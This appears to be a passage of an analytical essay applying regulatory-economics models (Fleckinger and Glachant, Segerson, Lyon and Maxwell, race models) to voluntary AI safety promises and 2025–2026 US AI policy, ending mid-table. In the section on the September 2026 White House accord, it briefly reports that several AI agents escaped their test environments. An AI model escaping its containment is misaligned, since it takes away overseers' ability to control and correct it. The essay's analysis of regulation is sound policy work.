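The functions in this example were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Welfare is 2*s* − *s*², where 2*s* is the benefit to everyone else and *s*² is the developer's cost. Passing a law with probability *p* costs the regulator *p*²/2, and the law sets *s* = 1, the level that maximises welfare. If the developer has promised *r*, the law would raise welfare from 2*r* − *r*² to 1, a gain of (1 − *r*)². The regulator chooses *p* to maximise *p*(1 − *r*)² − *p*²/2, which gives *p* = (1 − *r*)².

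The developer foresees this. It will pay 1 if the law passes and *r*² if it fails, so its expected cost is

```
(1 − r)² × 1  +  [1 − (1 − r)²] × r²
```

A larger promise makes the law less likely to pass but costs the developer more if it doesn't. The expected cost is lowest, at 0.44, when the promise *r* is 0.5. A promise of 0.2 leaves the law too likely to pass, and a promise of 0.8 commits the developer to too much, so either one raises the expected cost to about 0.65.

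| | No promise | Promise of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 1 | 0.25 |
| Developer's expected cost | 1 | 0.44 |
| Expected safety | 1 | 0.625 |
| Cost of legislating | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Welfare, after the cost of legislating | 0.50 | 0.78 |

(Fleckinger and Glachant assume that a law is never quite certain to pass. Here it is certain if the developer does nothing, which makes the numbers rounder.)

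Expected safety falls by more than a third, but welfare rises. The expected benefit to the people whom safety protects falls from 2 to 1.25, a loss of 0.75. The developer saves 0.56 and the regulator saves 0.47 on legislation, so total welfare rises by 0.28. Without the saving on legislation, it would fall by 0.19.

So the result depends on legislating causing a real loss of welfare. Fleckinger and Glachant include in this loss the other useful policies that the regulator has no time to pursue, which may be a serious loss for a small agency. In the illustration, passing the law for certain uses up half of the welfare it creates, which may seem too much. With a smaller loss, the developer would promise more safety, but the promise would add less welfare. If the loss were a tenth as large, the regulator would be more determined to legislate, and the developer would have to promise about 0.82.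 Expected safety would be 0.88, and welfare would rise from 0.95 to 0.97.

The promise always helps in this version of the model, whatever the exact functions. The regulator could put in as much effort as it would have without the promise. The law would then be just as likely to pass, and if it failed, the developer would still provide *r* instead of nothing. If the regulator puts in less effort, it does so because that is better still. This argument holds only if the regulator values safety correctly.

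### If missing safety means a catastrophe

The expected safety of 0.625 is the average of a 25 per cent chance of full safety and a 75 per cent chance of 0.5. Suppose that preventing a disaster takes safety of at least 0.8. The law would certainly have achieved this without the promise, but with the promise there is a 75 per cent chance of falling short. The formula 2*s* − *s*² hides the problem because it is almost flat near the top, so going from 0.8 to 1 adds only 0.04 to welfare. That may suit many kinds of pollution, where the last few tonnes do little damage, but it poorly describes a danger that only the last safeguard prevents.

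Suppose each unit of missing safety does society an extra 1 unit of harm that the formula leaves out, and the regulator takes this harm into account. The law is now worth (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*), so the regulator fights harder for it. The developer has to promise a safety level of about 0.69, the law passes with probability about 0.4, and expected safety is 0.82. Welfare still rises, from 0.50 to about 0.68.

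The outcome is worse if the regulator ignores the extra loss, because it then accepts the original promise of 0.5. On average, 0.375 of safety is missing. The apparent welfare gain of 0.28 disappears once the extra loss exceeds 0.75 per unit of missing safety. Officials might ignore this loss because they underestimate it, or because a difficult bill would hurt them politically today while a catastrophe would probably happen under someone else. In either case they would give up too much safety to avoid a legislative fight.

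Delay makes this problem more serious. In the illustration, the regulator makes one attempt at a law and the game ends. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017) models firms, activists and a regulator who interact over time, and finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. A year's delay in controlling a pollutant usually means another year of that pollution, but in the same time an AI developer may release the model that the law was supposed to stop.

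### If the government negotiates first

Governments often seek a voluntary agreement with firms, such as the White House accord of September 2026, before they try to pass a law. When Fleckinger and Glachant add this step between the firm's early promise and the regulator's attempt to legislate, their conclusion about the promise reverses.

In the model, the two sides always reach an agreement. Agreeing saves the regulator the cost of legislating and gives both sides a definite result instead of a gamble. The terms depend on what each side could expect if the talks failed and on who has more bargaining power.

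If the regulator has all the bargaining power in the running example, it can demand safety up to the point where the developer would rather face the legislative process. Without an early promise, the developer expects that process to cost it 1, so it will agree to *s* = 1. Welfare is then also 1, because nobody has to legislate. But if the developer has promised 0.5 in advance, refusing to sign costs it only 0.44. It will then agree to at most √0.4375, or about 0.66, and welfare falls to 0.885.

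The agreement requires more than the developer promised, so the promise does not directly affect what the developer ends up doing. But it lowers the level of safety agreed, because the developer has less to fear if the talks break down. A regulator would therefore be wrong to welcome the promise as a first step toward greater safety.

This matches the paper's general result that a firm that expects negotiations will restrain itself early only if doing so reduces what it later has to agree to. Since the agreement is already below the ideal level, any such reduction makes society worse off. The paper also finds that firms restrain themselves early only when the regulator's bargaining power is above a threshold.

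A developer facing a weak regulator has no reason to make an early promise. If the developer has all the bargaining power, it can offer the regulator just enough to match the welfare of 0.50 that legislating would bring, which takes a safety level of only 0.29. An early promise would improve the regulator's alternative to an agreement, so the developer would have to offer more.

A weak regulator would therefore do better if it could not negotiate at all. The developer would promise 0.5 to make a law less likely, as in the first version of the example, and welfare would be 0.78. A regulator with all the bargaining power gets 0.885 from an agreement, so it should keep the option. If the two sides have equal power, the agreement is about 0.56 and welfare is about 0.81, so negotiating is still slightly better. Fleckinger and Glachant show that there is always a level of regulator bargaining power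 below which a ban on voluntary agreements would help society. An earlier rule would have to impose the ban, because once a developer has made its promise, signing an agreement is always better than legislating, even for a regulator that had resolved not to sign one.

### When the order or the target of the effort changes

Fleckinger and Glachant contrast their result with Lyon and Maxwell's 2003 model. In that model, the government tries to pass a tax first and offers firms an agreement only if the tax fails. The agreement comes with a subsidy because the government can no longer threaten them with a law. Self-regulation raises welfare in that case. Fleckinger and Glachant consider their own sequence closer to practice in Europe and Japan, where firms usually sign agreements under the threat of legislation.

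Their result also has an exception. So far, the regulator's effort has made the law more likely to pass. Suppose instead that the legislature will certainly pass a law, and the regulator can only influence how strict it is. For example, suppose the legislature would require safety of 0.5 on its own, and moving the requirement to a level *L* costs the regulator (*L* − 0.5)². The regulator would push for 0.75, and welfare after the cost of that effort would be 0.875.

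In this case a small promise achieves nothing, because the regulator goes ahead with the same law. A promise of about 0.65 is enough to stop it, since the regulator is then as well off without a law. If the two sides can't negotiate, the developer promises that much and pays 0.42 instead of 0.56, while welfare stays at 0.875. If they can negotiate, the developer makes no early promise, because the regulator would treat it as an opening offer and ask for more. Self-regulation therefore doesn't change social welfare when only the strictness of the law is in question.

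Fleckinger and Glachant state that their original results still hold when the regulator can influence both the chance of a law and its strictness. American AI policy probably involves efforts to influence both, since in late 2026 it was uncertain whether Congress would pass a law and how strict it would be.

The results also hold when the firm can lobby against the law. In that version, the probability that the law passes is the regulator's share of what the two sides spend on influence. An early promise still makes a law less likely and weakens the regulator in later negotiations.

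With several firms, the least committed one can determine the agreement for all. Fleckinger and Glachant assume that every firm must sign or the regulator will legislate, and that the regulator has all the bargaining power. Exactly one firm then holds back in the first stage, while the others restrain themselves up to the level the agreement will require. The firm that holds back has the least to lose if the talks fail and the law does not pass, so the regulator can demand no more than that firm will accept. If the firms could coordinate beforehand, they would choose one firm to promise nothing, and the agreement would be even weaker. A government negotiating with AI developers might therefore do better to approach them before they have settled on a common position. Maxwell and colleagues recommend the opposite, because their game has no agreement to undermine.

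### Why a developer may hide that safety is cheap

All these models assume that the regulator knows what safety costs the firm, but the firm usually knows much better. In *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* (2016), Lyon and Maxwell explain why this difference in knowledge can discourage a firm from acting first. A firm that cleans up voluntarily may reveal that cleaning up is cheap for it, and a regulator with discretion over how strictly to treat the firm may then ask for more.

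A variation on the running example shows the size of the incentive. Suppose a safety level of *s* costs the developer *cs*², where *c* is either 1 or 2, and the regulator thinks both equally likely. Suppose also that the regulator can impose any level at no cost to itself. It would require 1 from a developer it knows has low costs, 0.5 from one it knows has high costs, and two thirds if it cannot tell. A low-cost developer therefore pays 1 if the regulator learns its costs are low, but only 0.44 if the regulator remains unsure.

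Now suppose the low-cost developer publicly commits to 0.8. A high-cost developer would never do this, because its cost would be at least 1.28, compared with 0.89 if it made no commitment and the regulator remained unsure. The regulator can therefore infer that the developer's costs are low, and raises the requirement to 1, which leaves the developer worse off than if it had made no commitment.

A promise reduces what a law would add, which makes the regulator less interested in legislating. But it may also show that safety costs less than the regulator had thought, which makes a strict law more attractive. Developers therefore have reason to choose promises that discourage legislation without revealing that safety is affordable, such as modest ones that any competitor could afford, and to emphasise how much their restraint costs them.

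A developer may avoid a sacrifice that would reveal its costs, which complicates the use of costly sacrifices as signals. If few developers promise much, that does not necessarily mean safety is expensive. An outside estimate of the cost, from an engineer or a former employee, would help the regulator more than waiting for a generous promise. The argument is weaker when the regulator must apply one standard to every developer, because a company's low costs would then have less influence on what that company has to do.

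### Evidence from toxic chemicals

The models predict that firms will restrain themselves more when a law seems more likely, and that their restraint will make a law less likely. The American record on toxic chemicals provides evidence about the first prediction.

From 1987, US law required manufacturers to report their releases of several hundred toxic chemicals. Maxwell and colleagues studied 17 of these, which they describe as otherwise unregulated. Total releases fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992. If the threat of regulation was responsible, releases should have been lower in states where citizens were better organised.

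To test this, they compared states in each of the six years. They divided releases by the value of goods shipped from the seven industries that produced most of the pollution, and measured the threat of regulation by membership in two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. The average state had 2.2 members per thousand residents. Since environmentalists may prefer to live in cleaner states, the researchers replaced actual membership with a prediction based on other characteristics, including education and voting.

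Releases per dollar of shipments were lower by 0.018, or about 5 per cent of the average of 0.357, for each additional member per thousand residents. The estimate is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. But releases per dollar of shipments also fell by about 0.033 a year across the states as a whole, for reasons the analysis does not identify, which could include better technology. Montana was the only state with no fall. One year of the general decline was nearly twice as large as the difference associated with an extra member per thousand. The threat of regulation may explain part of the decline too, but a comparison between states cannot show how much.

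The method also works only if education and voting affect pollution solely through environmental groups. That is doubtful, because a state with more graduates may also attract newer and cleaner factories within the same industry. Companies reported their own releases, so some of the decline could reflect changes in how they counted.

Maxwell and colleagues also cite James Hamilton, who found that companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. They also cite Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen, who found that the companies with the largest losses later cut their releases more than others in their industry. Those companies may have acted because publicity made regulation more likely, but their managers may equally have been responding to shareholders.

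In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to voluntarily cut their releases of 17 chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Releases of these chemicals fell by 42 per cent between 1991 and 1994, compared with 22 per cent for the other reported chemicals. The programme had no penalties, and Maxwell and colleagues suggest that it served as a warning of federal regulation. But the agency had chosen the chemicals, so they may have differed from the others before the programme began.

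Together, the data make it likely that the threat of regulation encouraged restraint, though the effect may have been modest. They do not show what firms do with no regulation at all, because a binding disclosure law was in force throughout. Before that law, citizens in many states could not easily have found out what local factories released. California's disclosure law for AI might likewise strengthen voluntary restraint by making it easier for people to learn what developers do, if the published frameworks contain information they can use.

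### Evidence on support for a law

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested the second prediction, that restraint weakens support for a law, in survey experiments with environmental activists, political officials and ordinary citizens. Participants first stated how strongly they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then read about companies that had agreed to restrain themselves, and answered again (summarized in Malhotra, 2019).

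The experiments varied how much the companies promised to do and whether all of them or only half would take part. In the packaging example, companies would use either 70 or 30 per cent recycled material. The researchers then used the answers to simulate a political contest over the rule.

Supporters of regulation won 68 per cent of the simulated contests when companies did nothing, 16 per cent when every company made the shallow promise, and 4 per cent when every company made the deep one. The number of companies making a promise mattered more than its depth, and Malhotra concludes that greenwashing may be effective if a whole industry does it.

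If people judge AI promises in the same way, the favourable result in the running example no longer holds. In that example, the developer had to promise 0.5 to reduce the chance of a law to 0.25, because the regulator looked at how much safety was still missing. If the whole industry could achieve the same reduction by jointly promising 0.1, the developer's expected cost would fall further, from 0.44 to 0.26. Expected safety would be only 0.325, and welfare would be 0.36, compared with 0.50 if there were no promise. An agreement that covers many developers, as the White House accord does, could have this effect even if it required little of them.

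The experiments probably overstate how easily a promise wins people over. Participants gave their second answer soon after reading about the promise, when no campaigner had criticised it and no company had broken it. They also had no reason to doubt that the companies would do as they said. Inferring political victories from survey answers requires assumptions about how much each group's opinion counts. Opinions about packaging may also change more easily than opinions about a technology that people fear. The difference between broad and deep promises is harder to dismiss, since all participants answered under similar conditions. Malhotra suggests that independent bodies audit what companies do and publicise the results, so that people can judge the depth of a promise as well as the number of companies that made it.

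## What happens if the regulator moves first?

A regulator can act before any developer has promised anything. It can impose a rule, or threaten to impose one if developers do too little. It can also promise not to regulate, perhaps to attract investment or to keep up with a rival country. As in the running example from the pollution models, safety of *s* costs the developer *s*², total welfare is 2*s* − *s*², and a law would set *s* = 1.

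### What a threat can obtain

*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models firms that sign a voluntary agreement because they fear legislation. In its single-firm case, there is always an agreement that both the firm and the regulator prefer to leaving the matter to the legislature. How much pollution the firm agrees to cut depends on how likely legislation is.

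Suppose a law would pass with probability *p* if the talks failed, and the regulator cannot change *p*. The developer would pay 1 if the law passed and nothing if it didn't, so it expects to pay *p*. An agreement on safety level *s* would cost it *s*² for certain, so it will sign only if *s*² is at most *p*, which means *s* can be at most √*p*. The regulator expects welfare of *p* from the legislature (leaving out the cost of legislating), so it will sign only if welfare under the agreement, 2*s* − *s*², is at least *p*.

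| Chance of a law | Least safety the regulator accepts | Most safety the developer accepts | Average safety without an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The developer is willing to accept more safety than the legislature would provide on average, because each further step costs more than the last. Going halfway for certain costs it 0.25, the same as a one-in-four chance (*p* = 0.25) of having to go all the way. But a regulator that bargains badly can get less than the legislature's average. At this value of *p*, the agreement could provide twice that average or only about half of it.

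Segerson and Miceli also found that a sufficiently likely law can bring about the ideal level of pollution control, though it may not. In the running example, the law would have to be certain to pass, because complying with the agreement costs the developer as much as complying with the law. In practice, an agreement may let a firm choose the cheapest method. If that reduced the developer's cost by a fifth, to 0.8*s*², the developer would accept full safety once *p* reached 0.8.

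Evidence from pollution control mostly supports the emphasis on threats. *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation* reports that the threat of regulation significantly reduced emissions, while voluntary commitments had little effect. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, cites several scholars who think voluntary approaches work best when backed by a strong threat.

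A threat against a whole industry gives each firm a reason to let the others make the cuts. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled firms that face an emissions tax unless their industry meets a target, and found that some will still cut emissions voluntarily. Suppose the tax would cost each of ten firms 1, and the industry can avoid it if six of them make cuts costing 0.7 each. If exactly six take part, none of them wants to leave, because leaving would trigger the tax. The other four pay nothing. Leaving some firms out may be acceptable for a pollutant that mixes in the air, but for AI it would fail the coverage test.

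### When only a later law can punish a breach

So far we have assumed that the developer keeps any agreement it signs. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, points out that almost no voluntary agreements are legally binding, apart from a few in the Netherlands and Belgium. If a firm breaks one, the regulator can only go back to the legislature. A firm may therefore sign an agreement it intends to break, just to postpone the law.

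In his model, legislators care about both social welfare and campaign contributions, so the developer can pay them to weaken the law. If they give welfare a weight of 0.64 and contributions 0.36, the law in the running example requires safety of 0.64 instead of 1. The developer spends 0.41 on compliance and 0.23 on lobbying, a total of 0.64. To avoid that expense, it would accept an agreement requiring safety of up to 0.8. An enforceable agreement therefore gives more safety than the law, because the developer can spend on safety what it would have spent on lobbying.

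Now suppose the law comes only after a breach, and the developer gives costs at that later date half the weight of costs today. The threat is then worth only 0.32, and the developer will keep an agreement of at most 0.57, which is less than the law would have required. With a weight of 0.9, it will keep an agreement of up to 0.76, which is again better than the law. Glachant concludes that either route can be better, depending on how much influence lobbying has and how patient the polluter is. A developer that expects the AI race to end soon is impatient, so it may readily sign an ambitious agreement and then break it.

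### Will the regulator carry out its threat?

In the running example, the regulator can influence the chance of a law at a cost of *p*²/2. Suppose it could bind itself to legislate against any developer that provided less than full safety. The developer's cost would be 1 whether it complied or not, so it might as well comply. The regulator would then get *s* = 1 and welfare of 1 without passing a law.

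But suppose the developer commits to 0.9 instead. A law would now add only (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 to welfare, so the regulator would work for it only until *p* reached 0.01. With so little to fear from the regulator, the developer has no reason to go as high as 0.9. It returns to the promise of 0.5 that suited it when it moved first, and the regulator gains nothing from its threat.

This is the flood-plain problem again, with the regulator as the party that won't want to do what it announced. Its threat is credible against a developer that does nothing, since a law would then add 1 to welfare, but much less credible against one that does most of what the regulator asked. If each unit of missing safety caused 1 extra unit of harm, as in the catastrophe version of the example, the regulator would respond to an offer of 0.9 by raising *p* to 0.11. That is still a weak threat, even though the last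 tenth of safety might be what prevents a disaster.

One remedy is to take the later decision away from the regulator. *Voluntary vs. Mandatory Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control* (Segerson, 1998) analyses a policy that offers farmers help with the cost of protecting water, and threatens them with mandatory controls or taxes if water quality misses a target set in advance. A legislature could make such a threat automatic by passing a law that takes effect on a given date unless developers have met a stated goal. This still requires passing a law, but it may be easier to pass than an immediate rule, because developers that expect to meet the goal have less reason to fight it. Once the law has passed, the slowness of the legislature makes the threat more credible, since anyone who wants to stop the rule has to pass another law.

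Legislators can postpone or weaken automatic measures they have enacted. In 2011 the US Congress set up automatic spending cuts that would take effect if a committee of its members failed to agree on savings. The committee failed, and Congress postponed the cuts by two months, let them begin in March 2013, and softened them before the end of that year. AI also lacks anything as measurable as water quality, and a trigger based on reported incidents would reward developers for concealing them.

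A sunset date has a similar effect. If a law that shields developers from regulation expires after two years unless legislators renew it, a developer that wants it renewed has a reason to behave well in the meantime. The threat of expiry is weaker if renewal is routine, or if two years is long enough for a developer to do what the threat was meant to deter.

The legislature can also give an agency the power to impose the rule later, so that most of the political effort is over by the time the agency has to decide. In the earlier example, the developer raised its promise from 0.5 to about 0.82 when legislating took a tenth of the effort, and delegating the power could have much the same effect. But the credibility of a delegated power depends on who controls the agency, since a president who opposes regulation can appoint people who will not use it.

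### Where a rule applies

A regulator that imposes a rule at once avoids these problems, but it has to decide whom to regulate. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari study this choice when there are two companies to regulate, the developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it to a field such as medicine. The regulator first announces minimum safety levels, or floors, for one or both companies. The companies then agree on how to share the revenue, the developer chooses how safe to make the model, and the specialist either keeps that level of safety or raises it. If either company walks away, neither earns anything.

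In the simplest version, safer products bring in more revenue. Let revenue equal the final safety level, let each company's cost be the square of the safety it adds, and suppose the two have agreed to split the revenue equally. (Safety in this model can go above 1, so the numbers are not comparable with those in the running example.) Without regulation, each company adds 0.25. The product's safety reaches 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

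Now the regulator requires the specialist to deliver safety of at least 0.49. The developer contributes nothing, knowing that the specialist will still meet the floor alone because doing so earns it a tiny profit and walking away earns it none. The developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, the specialist's falls to 0.005, and safety drops from 0.5 to 0.49.

That drop is small, but other floors cause larger ones. With an equal split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to the level of the floor, so a floor just above 0.375 would reduce safety by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer prefers to carry on as before. Above 0.5, the floor raises safety, although the developer still leaves as much of the work as it can to the specialist. Laufer and colleagues prove that some harmful floor exists however the revenue is divided, as long as both companies get a share and costs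 are quadratic, as they are here. They also simulate a version that has three specialists and includes performance as well as safety. A floor on the specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three fields, and the total fell too.

If the regulator sets a floor of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist, each company adds 0.5. Safety doubles, and each company earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, up from 0.1875 without regulation.

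The companies could not have reached this outcome simply by agreeing to it. If the developer added its 0.5, the specialist would do best to add only 0.25, for a total of 0.75. The specialist would then earn 0.31 and the developer 0.125. The developer foresees this, so without the law it would not add the 0.5. With the law in place, it can count on the specialist to do its part, which is why Laufer and colleagues describe regulation as a commitment device. They suggest that this may help explain why some firms openly ask for regulation. Each would be willing to give up something for a rule that also bound the other.

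Both results assume penalties strict enough to make every company comply, so the enforcement rate *e* is effectively 1. If the specialist might ignore its floor, the developer can rely on that floor less, which weakens both the harmful effect of the low floor and the beneficial effect of the pair. The model also assumes that customers pay for safety. Where the harm falls on outsiders, a floor can still make the product safer, but the companies are more likely to be worse off and to oppose it.

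### The case against acting early

The regulator in this example has to know what level of safety the companies would reach on their own. If it believes they would reach only 0.4 when they would have reached 0.5, a floor of 0.45 for the specialist looks like an improvement but lowers safety.

David Collingridge described the general difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can still change its course easily but can't foresee what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct.

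An example shows how much that last point matters. Suppose the regulator doesn't yet know whether a unit of safety is worth 2 to everyone else, as in the running example, or 0.4, and considers the two equally likely. The ideal level is 1 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. The regulator will learn the answer after a year, and the technology will matter for five years. If the regulator must choose one permanent level, 0.6 is best.

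| Policy | Average welfare over five years |
|---|---|
| Permanent rule of 0.6 from the start | 1.80 |
| No safety for a year, then the right rule | 2.08 |
| A kept promise of 0.5 for a year, then the right rule | 2.43 |
| Rule of 0.6 for a year, then the right rule | 2.44 |

In the table, waiting is better than a permanent rule, though it would not be if the technology mattered for only three years. A rule that the regulator can revise is better than either. So Collingridge's dilemma is mainly an argument against rules that are hard to change, and a government can avoid part of it with a review date or an adjustable threshold. A developer's promise that holds for the first year is almost as good as a temporary rule, because it protects people while the regulator learns. But the regulator must still be willing to legislate when the year is over, and the promise may have made it less willing.

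The calculation also ignores the chance that the disaster happens in the first year, and a pandemic, unlike a bad rule, cannot be undone. Early rules are not always hard to reverse. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and in May 2026 its governor signed a replacement based mainly on notices to the public. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original, and that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, thought the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. Supporters of strict rules might conclude that passing a law early does not guarantee it will last.

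### Promising not to regulate

If developers believe a government's promise not to regulate, *p* is zero. In the running example, √*p* is then also zero, and the developer agrees to nothing that costs it money. It may still spend on safety to please customers or avoid lawsuits, but no longer to prevent a law.

Such a promise can help if it is conditional. If a government promised not to tighten the rules for developers that met a certain standard, developers would lose their reason to hide how cheaply they can provide safety. With an unconditional promise, the government would give up the threat of tighter rules without requiring anything in return.

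American federal policy since late 2025 has been closer to the unconditional kind, but it goes further than ordinary restraint because the administration has also tried to stop the states from regulating. The legal means would be federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Congress had already rejected one attempt in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

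On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* recounts that the order also called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The White House published a framework for such a standard in March 2026. In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides state AI laws where the two conflict.

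At least one state bill seems to have failed under this pressure. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, had proposed that large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's leader that the bill was "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. It might have failed anyway, but developers had reason to lower their estimates of *p* in Utah.

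Other states were not deterred, and by June they were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Florida, which has a Republican governor, sued OpenAI that month, and in September its attorney general asked a court to bar the company from developing new models without safety guardrails. A promise not to regulate can be as fragile as a developer's promise. An executive order binds federal officials only until a president revokes it, and it doesn't bind Congress or the states. By the end of November 2026, none of the federal moves against state AI laws had become a statute.

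The administration behind the White House accord of September 2026 had already made clear that it disliked regulation, so developers risked little by refusing to sign. The theory predicts that they would then agree only to terms that burdened them little. Sanger (2026) reports that many of the executives were already taking the steps in the accord, which fits the prediction. But the companies also accepted one demand that was not in the voluntary pledges of 2023, to let outside experts work inside their development process and raise the alarm. The theory doesn't explain this well. Several AI agents had escaped their test environments over the summer, and the companies may have been more worried about the public, or the next government, than about this one.

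Sanger also quotes Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledges. Buchanan says the Biden administration knew pledges alone would not be enough, and so followed them with an executive order. Trump later overrode that order. A developer that signed in 2023 because it expected binding rules therefore saw the threat of regulation appear and disappear within about two years.

### The threat after the 2026 elections

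Congress had meanwhile begun work on a law. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have blocked state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers opposed the freeze. Because it had a fixed end date, developers would have known that states could act once it expired. But Fiefia said of such a limit that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

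In July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with audits and transparency reports for the largest developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would also have stopped states from adding their own obligations on transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports.

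Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would displace only weaker state laws. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

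Voluntary restraint depends heavily on whether states can later tighten a federal law. Suppose the federal law requires safety of 0.5, and there is a 36 per cent chance that states will later require 1. If the federal law is a *ceiling*, which no state may exceed, the developer faces no threat of stricter rules and stops at 0.5. If it is a *floor*, the developer expects to pay 0.36 × 1 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.52 unless it can dissuade the states from acting. To do so, it would agree to safety of up to √0.52, or about 0.72. With no federal law, the threat of state regulation could secure up to 0.6. A weak ceiling may therefore leave less safety than no federal law would, although it binds every developer and does not depend on how well anyone bargains.

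A federal law of either kind looks unlikely soon. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the new Senate, where it usually takes 60 votes to end debate on a bill and 67 to override a veto. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Keith reports that Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, did not expect a bill to become law in that time either. Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, expected some progress but doubted that it would produce a comprehensive law.

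The threat developers face therefore depends on how far ahead they look. If the chance of a federal law were 4 per cent over the next year and 36 per cent over the next four (both figures are invented), a developer that looked one year ahead would accept a safety level of at most 0.2. One that looked four years ahead, and weighted later costs as heavily as present ones, would accept up to 0.6. Developers in a race are more likely to take the shorter view. State legislatures may be the nearer threat, since Democrats also took full control of six more states in November and Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah.

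## How does competition between developers change the answer?

A developer can keep its promise in full and still add almost no safety. If it pauses for six months and a careless rival reaches the same capability in the meantime, the public faces the rival's model anyway. The pause might make the rival more reckless, because it has a chance to win, or more careful, because nobody is close behind.

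### Holding back in a race

Much of the later work on AI races starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016). Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. Disaster then follows with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level. Without a disaster, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *h*, where *h* measures how hostile the teams are to each other. In a disaster, every team gets 0.

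Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and *h* is 1, so losing is as bad as a disaster. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could choose just under 0.3 and win. The highest safety level at which the leader is sure to stay ahead is 0.2, because the runner-up can't overtake it even with no safety. The chance of disaster is then 80 per cent. If *h* is 0.5, the runner-up minds losing less, so the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *h*, up to a maximum of 1.

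More teams make the race more dangerous in this case, because the leader's margin over the second-place team tends to shrink. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1 and *h* is 1, the winner's average safety level is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger can rise when teams know more about each other's progress.

The teams in this model make no promises, but it is easy to add one. Suppose the leader binds itself to a safety level of 0.8. The runner-up then wins by choosing just under 0.6. Safety rises from 0.2 to almost 0.6, but the leader loses the race. Suppose instead that the runner-up binds itself to full safety. The leader then chooses full safety too, because the runner-up no longer threatens its lead. The runner-up would have lost anyway, so it gives up nothing by making the promise.

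This works less well if a third team is 0.3 behind the leader and has promised nothing. The leader then has to guard against that team and can raise its safety level only from 0.2 to 0.3. The runner-up's promise therefore lets the leader raise its safety level only as far as its lead over the nearest team that has made no promise. Each team in the model also chooses its safety level only once. A real developer can change course when a test goes badly or a rival releases a new model, which makes its caution harder for others to rely on.

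### When one developer's slowness spreads

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. The firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the working paper finds that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. An important reason is that a catastrophe would hurt every firm, whichever one caused it.

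An invented example shows how this can happen. Each developer puts a fraction *x* of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of winning is its share of all developers' total spending on speed, and if it wins, the chance of disaster is *x*. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and every developer loses 1 if there is a disaster. The example ignores any losses from waiting. One developer then binds itself to half its usual speed, and the others adjust.

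| | Two developers | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Share each spends on speed, with no promise | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Chance of disaster, with no promise | 20% | 29% |
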